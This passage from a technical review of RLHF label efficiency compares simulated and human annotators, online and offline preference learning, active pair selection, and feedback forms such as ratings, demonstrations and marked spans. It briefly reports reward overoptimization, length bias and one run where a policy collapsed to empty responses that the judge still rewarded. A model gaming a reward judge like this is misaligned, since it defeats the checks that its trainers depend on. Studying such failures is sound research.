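|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (finetuning on responses the reward model picked) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
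| Finetuning on the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The paper's main result is a rank correlation of 0.98 between people's ranking of the models and the simulator's, where 1 means an identical order. That includes models such as GPT-4, which Dubois and colleagues evaluated but didn't train. For the six models in the table, the correlation is 0.94. Two of the six learned only from example responses, and the other four used preference labels. People and the simulator ranked those four in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

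This is good evidence that a simulator can distinguish strong methods from weak ones, but feedback efficiency also depends on the size of the gaps between methods. PPO led best-of-1,024 by 1.8 points in simulation and 4.4 points with people. Every method also used the same 10,000 comparisons, so there are no learning curves or label-savings ratios to compare.

The number of labels needed may not carry over either. Reversing a quarter of the labels leaves half of the signal, so a method needs about four times as many labels to learn the same thing. The simulated training labels were noisier than the human ones, differing from the majority choice 43% of the time. Dubois and colleagues also used a KL penalty for PPO that was ten times as strong with human labels as with simulated ones, though part of that difference may reflect a different scale of rewards.

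The experiment with people was also fairly narrow. The instructions were simple, and all the trained models started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers kept only crowdworkers who agreed with them on more than 70% of a set of test questions, and later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This screening probably made people and the simulator look slightly more alike than they would have with ordinary annotators.

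### How a simulator can mislead

A simulator that both labels the training data and judges the result can show an improvement that people don't see. In AlpacaFarm, PPO trained on simulated labels scored ten points higher than its starting model when the simulated annotators judged it. When people judged the best PPO model trained this way, it won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the starting model. The win rate was 50% with training on the more consistent GPT-4 labels and 55% with training on human labels. The noisy simulator was useful for ranking methods but poor for training a model that people liked.

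Length and style cause a different problem, because people and simulated annotators share some preferences. Dubois and colleagues found that people chose the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. People chose responses containing lists 69% of the time, and simulated annotators 63%. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. After PPO, they averaged 683 with human labels (at 40 training steps) and 638 with simulated labels (at 20 steps). The simulator had predicted people's behaviour well, but both may have been rewarding length, and the longer answers still contained made-up facts.

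Simulated annotators also tended to pick the first response, so Dubois and colleagues shuffled the order. Shuffling stops this bias from favouring either method, but the bias still adds noise. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes that even state-of-the-art judges still depart systematically from human judgements.

Simulated noise can favor the method being tested. If an experiment draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's assumption about mistakes is exactly right, and the mistakes average out as labels accumulate. But a human annotator who misunderstands the instructions makes the same mistake every time, and more labels from them won't correct it.

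An oracle favours methods that select pairs of responses with similar scores. If two scores differ by 0.1, a person would pick the better response only 52.5% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula, whereas an oracle always picks it. Active selection often chooses such pairs because their outcome is hard to predict, so it may look much more efficient with an oracle than it would with people.

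Finally, most simulators represent only one person's taste. *LEMUR* (2026) reports that two of its researchers each trained a simulated running robot, one preferring speed and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each gave 200 labels in under half an hour, and the resulting policies moved in visibly different ways. If an experiment mixed those 400 labels together, a reward model that assumes a single taste would treat the disagreements as noise. AlpacaFarm's 13 annotators disagree with one another, but mostly because they run on different language models, which is a poor substitute for disagreement among people who want different things.

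### Results that changed when people supplied the labels

The largest set of comparisons in control tasks comes from Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*. They recruited about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics and compared their labels with an oracle's. One of their tests compared two reward model designs. The simpler design scores each moment of a clip separately, while the other, a transformer, can take the rest of the clip into account. The table shows average scores (higher is better) on nine walking and running tasks for three algorithms that train policies on fixed data.

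| Algorithm | Simple design, oracle | Transformer, oracle | Simple design, people | Transformer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |

With TD3BC, the simple design scores 11 points higher than the transformer when the labels come from the oracle, but 20 points lower when they come from people. Yuan and colleagues also ran the three algorithms on mazes and robot-hand tasks, making nine comparisons in all. The transformer scored higher in four of them with oracle labels and in eight with human labels. Each score averages only three runs and some of the gaps are tiny, so a few of these reversals may be due to chance. Still, a team testing only with an oracle would have had little reason to choose the transformer.

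In all five Atari games that Yuan and colleagues tried, policies trained on human labels had a higher average score than policies trained on the oracle's labels, so the human labels weren't simply a worse version of the oracle's. In Breakout, the average was 33.5 with human labels and 3.0 with the oracle's.

People may apply a different standard from the programmed reward. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports high disagreement between people and scripted teachers on every task it examined. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the true reward on 60% of pairs in one robot-hand dataset and 55% in another. Random answers would contradict it only about half the time, so the people in the first dataset, at least, were probably judging something other than that reward, although the paper treats the disagreement as noise.

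Active selection is the clearest case of a claimed saving in labels that disappeared with human annotators. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 control tasks. Choosing the pairs expected to be most informative beat random choice for all five with oracle labels, but for none with Yuan and colleagues' crowdsourced labels. None of the reward models predicted the human labels well, and Zhou and Biyik suspect this was because the crowd had a mixture of preferences. The result might be different with a single careful annotator, which is the case they designed their method for.

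*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that its method was ahead on average with both human and scripted labels, but the size of the lead depended on the type of label because one competitor did much worse with scripted ones. Agreement between human and scripted results proves little if the tasks are too easy. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin (2023) found that even a trivial reward function produced a good policy on many tasks with fixed data.

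For language models, most recent checks of simulated annotators against people test the AI judge used at the end of an experiment. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), ten volunteers compared the outputs of two methods for improving prompts, and on average 87% of them agreed with the AI judge. The comparison used only 20 examples, all chosen because the judge had scored the two outputs differently, so agreement is probably lower on closer cases. AlpacaFarm still seems to be the most thorough test in which researchers also retrained the competing methods on human labels.

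Three findings have held up reasonably well with human annotators: policies can learn from a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons by non-experts, optimizing too hard against a reward model eventually makes results worse, and methods that are far apart in simulation tend to keep their order. None of these is a label-savings ratio, which carries over only if switching to people increases both methods' label requirements by the same factor. Suppose method A needs 8,000 oracle labels and method B needs 2,000. If people's mistakes double both requirements, the ratio is still 4. If B depends on close comparisons and needs six times as many human labels, the requirements become 16,000 and 12,000, and the ratio falls to 1.3. Asghari and colleagues' large savings and Oh and colleagues' finding that active selection hardly helps both come from simulated labels, so either result could change with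 human annotators.

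## Does it save labels to use the model's current outputs and to choose which to label?

Asghari and colleagues found a tenfold saving in labels and Oh and colleagues found almost none, but they were mostly testing different claims. The tenfold saving comes from comparing a method that collects labels online and selects them actively with a method that does neither. Oh and colleagues collected all their labels online and tested only whether active selection beats picking pairs at random, so online collection itself could still save many labels.

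### Why current outputs might be worth more

Suppose only half of an assistant's early answers to tenants mention fair wear and tear. The reward model learns from the first few thousand labels to score those answers higher, and after some training every answer mentions it. The answers now differ in other ways, such as whether they give the right deadline for returning a deposit. Hardly any of the old labels reflect that difference, so the reward model's scores on it are barely better than chance, while a new label comparing two current answers can capture it directly. New labels can also catch overoptimization, because annotators can mark down padded answers before training ends.

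Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured part of this effect without adding any labels in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, in place of people, to relabel response pairs in four public datasets. The offline method trained a policy directly on those pairs. The online method used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, then used that model to compare new responses from the policy throughout training, with no new labels from the larger model. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons. Their best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method.

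They then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. This barely helped on three of the four datasets, even though the data were the same. A pair seems to be most useful while the policy is still likely to write responses like the ones in it. Pairs written by the finished, much better policy were also disappointing, but it helped if at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) similarly notes that training on fresh pairs first and old pairs afterwards doesn't fix the mismatch between the data and the policy, because training still ends on the old pairs.

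Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the timing doesn't have to be exact and that annotators can return labels in batches. The gap between online and offline methods shrank only slowly as Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, but even their largest policy is small by current standards.

### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when the new responses get new labels as well. They started from a finetuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts, with one label per prompt. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It drew each choice at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes picked the response it scored lower. They compared four methods:

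| Method | Source of the responses | Pair sent for labelling | Update schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Two random responses | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Most recently retrained policy | Two random responses | Full retraining every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The two out of 16 with the most uncertain preference | Every 64 labels |

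Even the offline method trains the policy on its own fresh responses, which a fixed reward model scores. Tang and colleagues would have called this method online, so the tenfold saving is over a baseline that already had the advantage they measured.

Information-directed exploration estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of 100 small networks that share the main body of the reward model. Each network starts from different random values and includes a part that training never changes. Their predictions tend to agree for responses similar to those with labels and to differ for others. The method calculates the variance of the predicted preference across the ensemble for every pair among the 16 responses, then sends the pair with the highest variance to the annotator. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance that A wins, the variance is zero and the method won't select the pair. If half predict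 10% and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16 and the pair is a good candidate. Choosing by variance is better than choosing pairs with predictions near 50%, because a label gives the reward model very little information when both responses really are equally likely to win.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral."

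The online methods also needed a change to the training signal. For each response in a pair, the policy update uses

signal = predicted chance of winning − 1/2 + ε

Training makes a response more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. Asghari and colleagues add a small constant, ε, to each response's signal and call it an affirmative nudge. Without ε, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. With ε at 0.05, an invented value, they get +0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, their online policies improved for a while and then rapidly got worse. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint helped, but gave lower win rates than the nudge did.

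They don't explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that making a bad response less likely doesn't determine which responses become more likely instead. Many such updates could shift probability towards text that no annotator has judged, and the nudge counteracts this by favouring, on balance, the kinds of responses the policy already writes.

### How much of the saving comes from selection?

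All three alternatives did better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration did best. Offline and periodic RLHF differ only in which policy generates the responses to be labelled, so the gap between them is the cleanest evidence that labelling more recent outputs helps. That gap can't explain any saving at 20,000 labels, though, because periodic RLHF first retrains at 25,600 labels and is identical to offline RLHF until then.

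Online RLHF differs from offline RLHF in more than how recent its labels are. It uses the affirmative nudge and updates the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, where offline RLHF uses two random ones. After each labelled batch, it trains on a batch of unlabelled prompts. Some of its advantage may therefore come from making better use of the reward model. Asghari and colleagues developed each method by trial and error, so they may have tried these features offline without success, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

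Information-directed exploration shares these features with online RLHF and differs mainly in how it picks the pair, so the gap between their curves is a reasonable measure of active selection's effect. That gap favours selection. But the paper gives a label-savings ratio only for the complete method against offline RLHF, and selection can account for only part of that tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active exploration reported savings of two to five times. For example, Ji, He and Gu matched DPO's performance with about half as many queries in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*.

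The saving in labels doesn't seem to require much more text generation. According to the paper, the online methods generate 32 responses per label and offline RLHF generates four. The online methods therefore generate 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels, while offline RLHF generates 800,000 for 200,000 labels. Scoring the responses and updating the models take additional compute.

One weakness of the evaluation is that the same simulator supplied the labels for all four methods and judged the finished policies. This doesn't obviously favour any of them, but a method that learns faster from a simulator also learns its quirks faster, so the difference might be smaller with a different judge.

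The label counts also leave out the judgements that Asghari and colleagues used to choose checkpoints. For offline RLHF, they saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 tuning prompts. Over 200,000 labels, this comes to about 20 checkpoints and 20,000 simulated judgements, as many as information-directed exploration needed for training. Including them would raise offline RLHF's label count by about 10%. Including the labels from tuning could matter more, and would make the online methods look worse. A team using human judges would need more judgements to identify the best checkpoint, because a person gives only a choice for each comparison, while the simulator gave an exact probability.

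### The thousandfold projection

To predict savings at larger budgets, Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate against the starting model and n is the number of labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b sets how quickly losses become rarer. If b is 0.1, doubling the labels removes about 7% of the remaining losses.

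Two methods have the same win rate when (n/a)^b is the same for both. If r is the online exponent divided by the offline one, then multiplying the online labels by 50 means multiplying the offline labels by 50^r to keep up. The headline figures are enough to work out r. Going from 20,000 online labels to 1 million is a factor of 50, and going from 200,000 offline labels to 1 billion is a factor of 5,000. So r is log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2. The projected saving is very sensitive to this number:

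| Ratio of exponents (r) | Offline labels needed to match 1 million online labels | Label-savings ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
| 1.8 | 229 million | about 230 |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 |
| 2.2 | 1 billion | about 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | about 3,500 |

The paper gives no margin of error for r, which would be hard to measure precisely. Suppose the exponents are 0.22 online and 0.10 offline, so r is 2.2. If the offline exponent were actually 0.122, r would be 1.8 and the projected saving would shrink by more than three-quarters. For an offline policy with a 60% win rate at 20,000 labels, the predicted win rate at 200,000 labels is 68.2% with an exponent of 0.10 and 69.8% with 0.122. The choice of test prompts or the training seed could easily cause a difference that small.

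The form of the curve matters at least as much. This one assumes that every method's win rate eventually approaches 100%, so offline RLHF could always match the online method with enough labels. Under the square-root-of-log law, the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels would grow to only about 25-fold at 1 million, if the online method's relative advantage stayed constant. The saving plausibly grows with the budget, since it does under both curves. But the 1,000-fold figure comes mostly from the choice of curve and from extending the offline results to 5,000 times as many labels as anyone tested.

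### Active selection against an online baseline

In April 2026, Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of choosing which outputs to label by using a random baseline that also drew on the model's current outputs. They used online DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. The settings imply about 10,000 labels per run.

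Active preference learning (APL) selects pairs to label in two steps. It first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses are least predictable. Among the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, β·log(p/p0). APL therefore selects for uncertain prompts, not for pairs whose outcome is in doubt.

The paper's detailed results cover 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three training seeds each. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them:

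| Judge | Combinations tested | Random selection ahead | APL ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (weak reward model) | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork (strong reward model) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver (safety reward model) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Many of these differences are small, but random selection was ahead every time a GPT-5 model was the judge. The largest of those gaps was for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where random selection reached 85% and APL 66%.

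APL led by more than five points in five combinations. In all five, random selection's win rate had a standard deviation of about 20 points or more across seeds, so the lead probably reflects a few failed runs. In one example of a failed run, when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with the safety judge, average response length fell from 206 characters to 4 by step 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%, apparently because the judge often scored empty responses above real answers.

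APL prevented these collapses for Gemma-2B on harmlessness with both Beaver and DeBERTa, but it doesn't prevent them in general. With DeBERTa as the judge on general instructions, Llama-3.2-3B did well under random selection, but under APL its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.4 points. With Skywork on the same task, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under both methods.

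According to the paper's set-up and results, the judge that labelled the pairs in each combination also scored the finished policy, although one passage describes using a separate judge for evaluation. The accuracy tests don't depend on the judge, and neither method was consistently ahead on those either.

APL's extra computing costs little compared with human labeling. A cycle took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection. If the processor rents for $4 an hour, the additional 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, less than a third of the $0.67 that Lee and colleagues estimated for one human label. With human annotators, APL would save money if it saved even one label per cycle. The stronger objection is that this experiment gives little reason to expect it to save any. However, Oh and colleagues compared win rates only at the end of a fixed budget. APL might have reached the same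 win rate with fewer labels, which only learning curves would show.

### Why both results can be right

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the different baselines. The random-selection baseline in Oh and colleagues' experiment already benefited from labelling the model's current outputs. That benefit accounts for an unknown share of Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving.

The studies also used the labels to train different things. Asghari and colleagues trained a reward model, while Oh and colleagues trained the policy directly. A pair that teaches a reward model something new isn't necessarily a good example for a policy to learn from. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the same selection rules for both purposes in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, each of 30 open models wrote a response, a selection rule picked two, and a language model labelled them. The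 researchers then trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model on the resulting dataset. The table shows how much each improved over the starting model, measured by the average score on four tests for the policy and the score on one test for the reward model.

| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
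| Largest gap in quality on an optimistic estimate (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Largest gap in quality on randomly drawn estimates (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than choosing at random, but a slightly better reward model. This fits the results of the other two papers, but the evidence is weak because the reward models differed by only 0.019 on the reward-model test, and Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

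Choosing pairs with a large expected gap in quality worked well for both. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones, a label-savings ratio of at least 6. A large part of the policy's improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares responses. Without that test, the average gain from DRTS (0.083) was still more than twice the gain from random selection (0.036).

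APL also selects for large quality gaps. It may have done so poorly because it estimates those gaps with the policy that is still being trained, and because all its candidates come from that policy and so may not differ much in quality. Melikidze and colleagues estimated quality with an ensemble that learned from the labels, and they chose among responses from models of very different ability. Their best rules might lose much of their advantage if every response came from the same model.

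Other evidence suggests that the choice of rule matters more than whether the method uses DPO. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which chose 50 pairs at a time for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, reports higher average rewards than random selection and than an earlier rule on which APL is based. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) combined two aims, comparing the best candidate with strong rivals and with rivals whose chances were uncertain. On a simple two-dimensional test problem, weighting the aims equally took fewer queries than pursuing either alone. The paper's language-model experiment used a model with only 70 million parameters, so it provides little evidence about current systems.

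The number of labels and the size of the model may matter too. An ensemble's disagreements don't mean much until it has learned from labels, and Asghari and colleagues used label budgets up to 20 times as large as Oh and colleagues'. Larger pretrained models could also leave less for selection to improve. Oh and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their result, but they didn't test any model above 7 billion parameters.

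### Tournaments and a theoretical guarantee

The simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos produced a similarly large saving. Their method, which pairs items as in a Swiss chess tournament, finished in fewer than 2,500 comparisons. The usual approach of fitting Bradley-Terry scores to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it, about 7 times as many.

With 100 items and 2,500 comparisons, each item takes part in about 50, so the method can score it reliably and choose suitable opponents. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that in reward modelling each response usually appears in just one comparison. The result can't then be used to choose that response's next opponent, and the reward model has to predict scores for new responses from their text. The ratio of 7 therefore applies to ranking a fixed list, such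 as a hundred candidate answers to one important question, and we may learn little from it about training a chat model.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prove that choosing which pairs to label can save labels when the labels on some pairs help predict preferences in others. Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they aim to predict the preferred response in every available pair. Their method keeps a confidence interval for the difference in reward within each pair. If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, it identifies the preferred response, even if the size of the difference is still uncertain. The method requests each new label for the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero.

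Their simplest example has d pairs, and labels on one pair give no information about the others. The difference in reward is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. Determining the sign of a difference m takes roughly 1/m² labels, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Their method uses a few labels on each easy pair and the rest on the hard one, about d + 1/ε² in total. A method based only on the width of the intervals spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, about d/ε² in total. With 100 pairs and ε at 0.1, the first method needs 200 labels and the second needs 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

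The example assumes that labelling the same pair repeatedly gives independent answers, which in practice means asking many people. The goal is also debatable, because half of those 200 labels go towards settling a near-tie. If two responses are almost equally good, it hardly matters to users which one the policy gives. Zhao and Jun leave open how better predictions of preference affect the final policy.

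Averaged over 50 runs, their method predicted preferences in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data more accurately than random selection and four other rules. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a simple scoring layer on the labels. They also used the resulting reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. On average, their method did better than every alternative, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

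### Reusing the labels for another model

Developers often reuse old preference data, so a dataset that improves one policy with very few labels may still be a poor choice if it doesn't help the next. Labels on a policy's current outputs seem to be less useful when reused to train another policy. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B on the model's own responses and, separately, on responses from a smaller model, aya-3B. Training on its own responses improved EuroLLM-9B's results in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's responses, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly worse.

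The datasets that Melikidze and colleagues selected seem to transfer better. The reward model that chose the pairs was separate from the one they later trained and tested. Choosing pairs with large gaps kept its advantage across four sets of prompts. It also kept its advantage with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, although random selection came much closer with those algorithms when the dataset was large. The responses came from 30 models other than the policy in training, so the data didn't depend on that policy's current weaknesses. But every policy and reward model in these tests started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so a dataset selected this way might work less well for a different starting model.

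Neither study trained a second model on pairs that an ensemble had chosen for the first. Until someone does, a team that expects to replace its model within a year has a good reason to label some random pairs as well. Random pairs don't depend on what one model was uncertain about, and the team can also use them as a baseline to check whether active selection saves labels.

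## Which form of feedback gives the most for its cost?

Besides comparing two responses, annotators can write an answer themselves, rank several, score one, or mark the sentence that is wrong. For language models, the evidence favours collecting a small number of written answers, then a much larger number of preference labels. Asking annotators to give a reason or mark a passage also seems to add information for very little extra time. However, few studies measure how long each form takes, and a method that looks better per annotator or per example can look worse per hour.

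### What the learner gains

A demonstration is a response that the annotator writes for the model to imitate. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which better options are exponentially more likely to be picked. Under that assumption, a perfectly reliable expert who writes one answer has preferred it to every other possible answer. One demonstration therefore implies a great many comparisons, but most are with text that no trained model would produce. A correction, in which the annotator improves an existing response, implies only one comparison, between the old version and the new one, but it concerns a mistake the model made.

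A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A ranking of five responses has 120 possible orders, so it carries up to 6.9 bits. With the housing charity's timings, the ranking gives about 1.5 bits per minute, compared with 0.5 for a pair. The advantage in training is probably smaller, because all five responses answer the same prompt. Hou and colleagues found that adding questions helped a reward model more than adding solutions to the same questions.

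Annotators can also say how much better one response is than another. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes earlier work in which these graded comparisons did better than simply choosing the better response.

A rating needs only one response, and a score from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.3 bits of information. But one person's 4 may be another's 3. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote is a two-level rating, so it has the same problem, though a chatbot's users may provide votes for free.

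Feedback on parts of a response shows where the fault is. Suppose an answer to a tenant's question is excellent except for a wrong deadline. A preference label against the answer applies to all of it, so the reward model needs many other labels before it learns that the deadline was the problem. An annotator who underlines the deadline identifies the error directly.

### Minutes instead of queries

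In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) timed a person giving two kinds of feedback to a simulated racing car. The person first drove for about five minutes in a simulator learned from recordings, then judged material from those drives. For sparse labels, the person marked single moments as good (reaching new track), unsafe (touching grass or the kerb) or neutral. For preferences, the person picked the better of two short clips. On average, a sparse label took 1.66 seconds and a preference took 7.09 seconds.

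The best car trained on sparse labels needed 2,205 of them, 4.4 times the 500 preferences needed by the best car trained on plain preferences, but both sets of feedback took people about an hour to give (61 and 59 minutes). Neither comparison measures how much feedback preferences save for the same performance, because the two cars didn't drive equally well. When Kazantzidis and colleagues plotted performance against minutes of feedback, preferences did considerably better from about 20 minutes onwards.

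One person gave most of the feedback, and the two kinds of feedback trained reward models with different designs, so the form of feedback may not explain the whole difference. A second person took a similar amount of time to give preferences. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs they were shown, some because the simulator produced garbled images, so part of their time produced no labels.

People can also spend longer waiting than labelling. ReQueST, an older method included in the study, computes new clips between rounds of feedback. Its best version needed about 102 minutes of sparse labelling and another 242 minutes of computing while the person waited.

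### Ratings and comparisons by the same experts

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Each expert rated the 50 paintings in one category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition, and then compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities. Their use of the scale varied widely, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65. The experts agreed more when comparing (0.795) than when rating (0.697), on a measure where 1 means identical rankings.

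A single rating took about as long as a single comparison. Median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per painting for ratings and from 21 to 28 seconds per pair for comparisons. But each expert had to rate 50 paintings and compare 612 pairs, so the ratings took about 7 hours in total and the comparisons took 108.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that comparisons give a more stable ranking per annotator, but their figures suggest that ratings give a more stable ranking per hour. One expert's comparisons took about 7.2 hours and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. Because the reference rankings differ, the two correlations can only be compared roughly. The experts probably also compared more pairs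 than they needed to, since when a language model made the comparisons instead, the ranking had nearly stopped changing well before 612 pairs.

The large difference in hours wouldn't hold for ordinary preference data, where each response usually appears in only one pair. Annotators would then read two responses for each comparison and one for each rating.

### Reasons and marked passages

If annotators spend most of their time reading, asking for slightly more feedback afterwards should add little time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) supports this with timings for long responses to difficult questions. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two responses, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked.

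A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and each rewrite produced a new training pair in which the revised version was preferred to the original. On average, two annotated responses yielded 10.4 training pairs instead of one, which cut the human time per pair from 419 seconds to about 44. But the extra pairs repeat most of the same text, and each is useful only if the language model improved the passage, so this doesn't amount to a tenfold reduction in feedback.

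Marking passages takes time even without a comparison. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers averaged 129 seconds per text, at a cost of about 50 cents.

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested a simpler addition. The person said whether each clip was safe and chose between the clips only if both were. This took 7.88 seconds, 7% longer than the 7.36 seconds for a preference that allowed ties. The resulting car left the road significantly less often than the car trained without the safety questions, but it scored lower. The extra time is therefore worthwhile only if safety matters more than speed.

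| Judgement | Time |
|---|---|
| Label one moment of a racing game | 1.7 seconds |
| Choose between two short driving clips | 7.1 seconds |
| Choose between two clips, with safety questions | 7.9 seconds |
| Rate a painting on five qualities | 12–46 seconds |
| Compare two paintings on five qualities | 21–28 seconds |
| Mark passages in one text | 129 seconds |
| Choose between two long responses | 419 seconds |
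| Choose between two long responses and mark passages | 455 seconds |

Choosing between two options takes anywhere from 7 seconds to 7 minutes. The time depends far more on what people are judging than on whether they rate it or compare it.

### Demonstrations or preferences?

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) is the most thorough test of how to divide a budget between demonstrations and preference labels. It covers more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions, and school mathematics. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget. Each model first imitated the demonstrations and then learned from the preferences, usually through DPO. The main models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion.

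Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, performance generally rose with the share of preferences, as long as some demonstrations remained. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations matched 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. This fourfold reduction compares a good split with a poor one, so it would be smaller against the best split of 20,000 examples.

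Small models given preference training without any demonstrations improved little or not at all on any task, and even the 8-billion-parameter Llama made only modest progress in mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed this, raising results on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 15–20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues checked 50 answers by hand to see what had gone wrong. The untrained model often gave an answer with no working, even when told to solve the problem in steps. After training on 10,000 preference examples, it attempted some steps but rarely followed the required format. When asked for the price of a pair of boots, it wrote a few lines of algebra and then kept repeating the same meaningless sum. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preferences set out the steps properly and got the right answer, $104.

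DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model probably explains much of this. The preferred answers were step-by-step solutions, which the starting model hardly ever wrote. Training on a few demonstrations makes the model write in that style regularly, and DPO can then improve the quality of the steps. Weakening the penalty helped a little, which fits this explanation.

The advantage of demonstrations at small budgets is less certain. Raghavendra and colleagues used the same training settings at every budget, and their learning rate for preferences was one-tenth of their rate for demonstrations. Lower rates are normal for DPO, but two passes through 100 examples in batches of 16 give only about 14 updates, so the preference-trained models may have barely changed. Tuning the settings for small budgets could narrow the gap.

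The mathematics budget also leaves out some demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues produced the responses for the preference data with a model they had already trained on 1,000 maths demonstrations. Even the runs labelled as using only preferences depended on those demonstrations, which a team starting from nothing would have to pay for.

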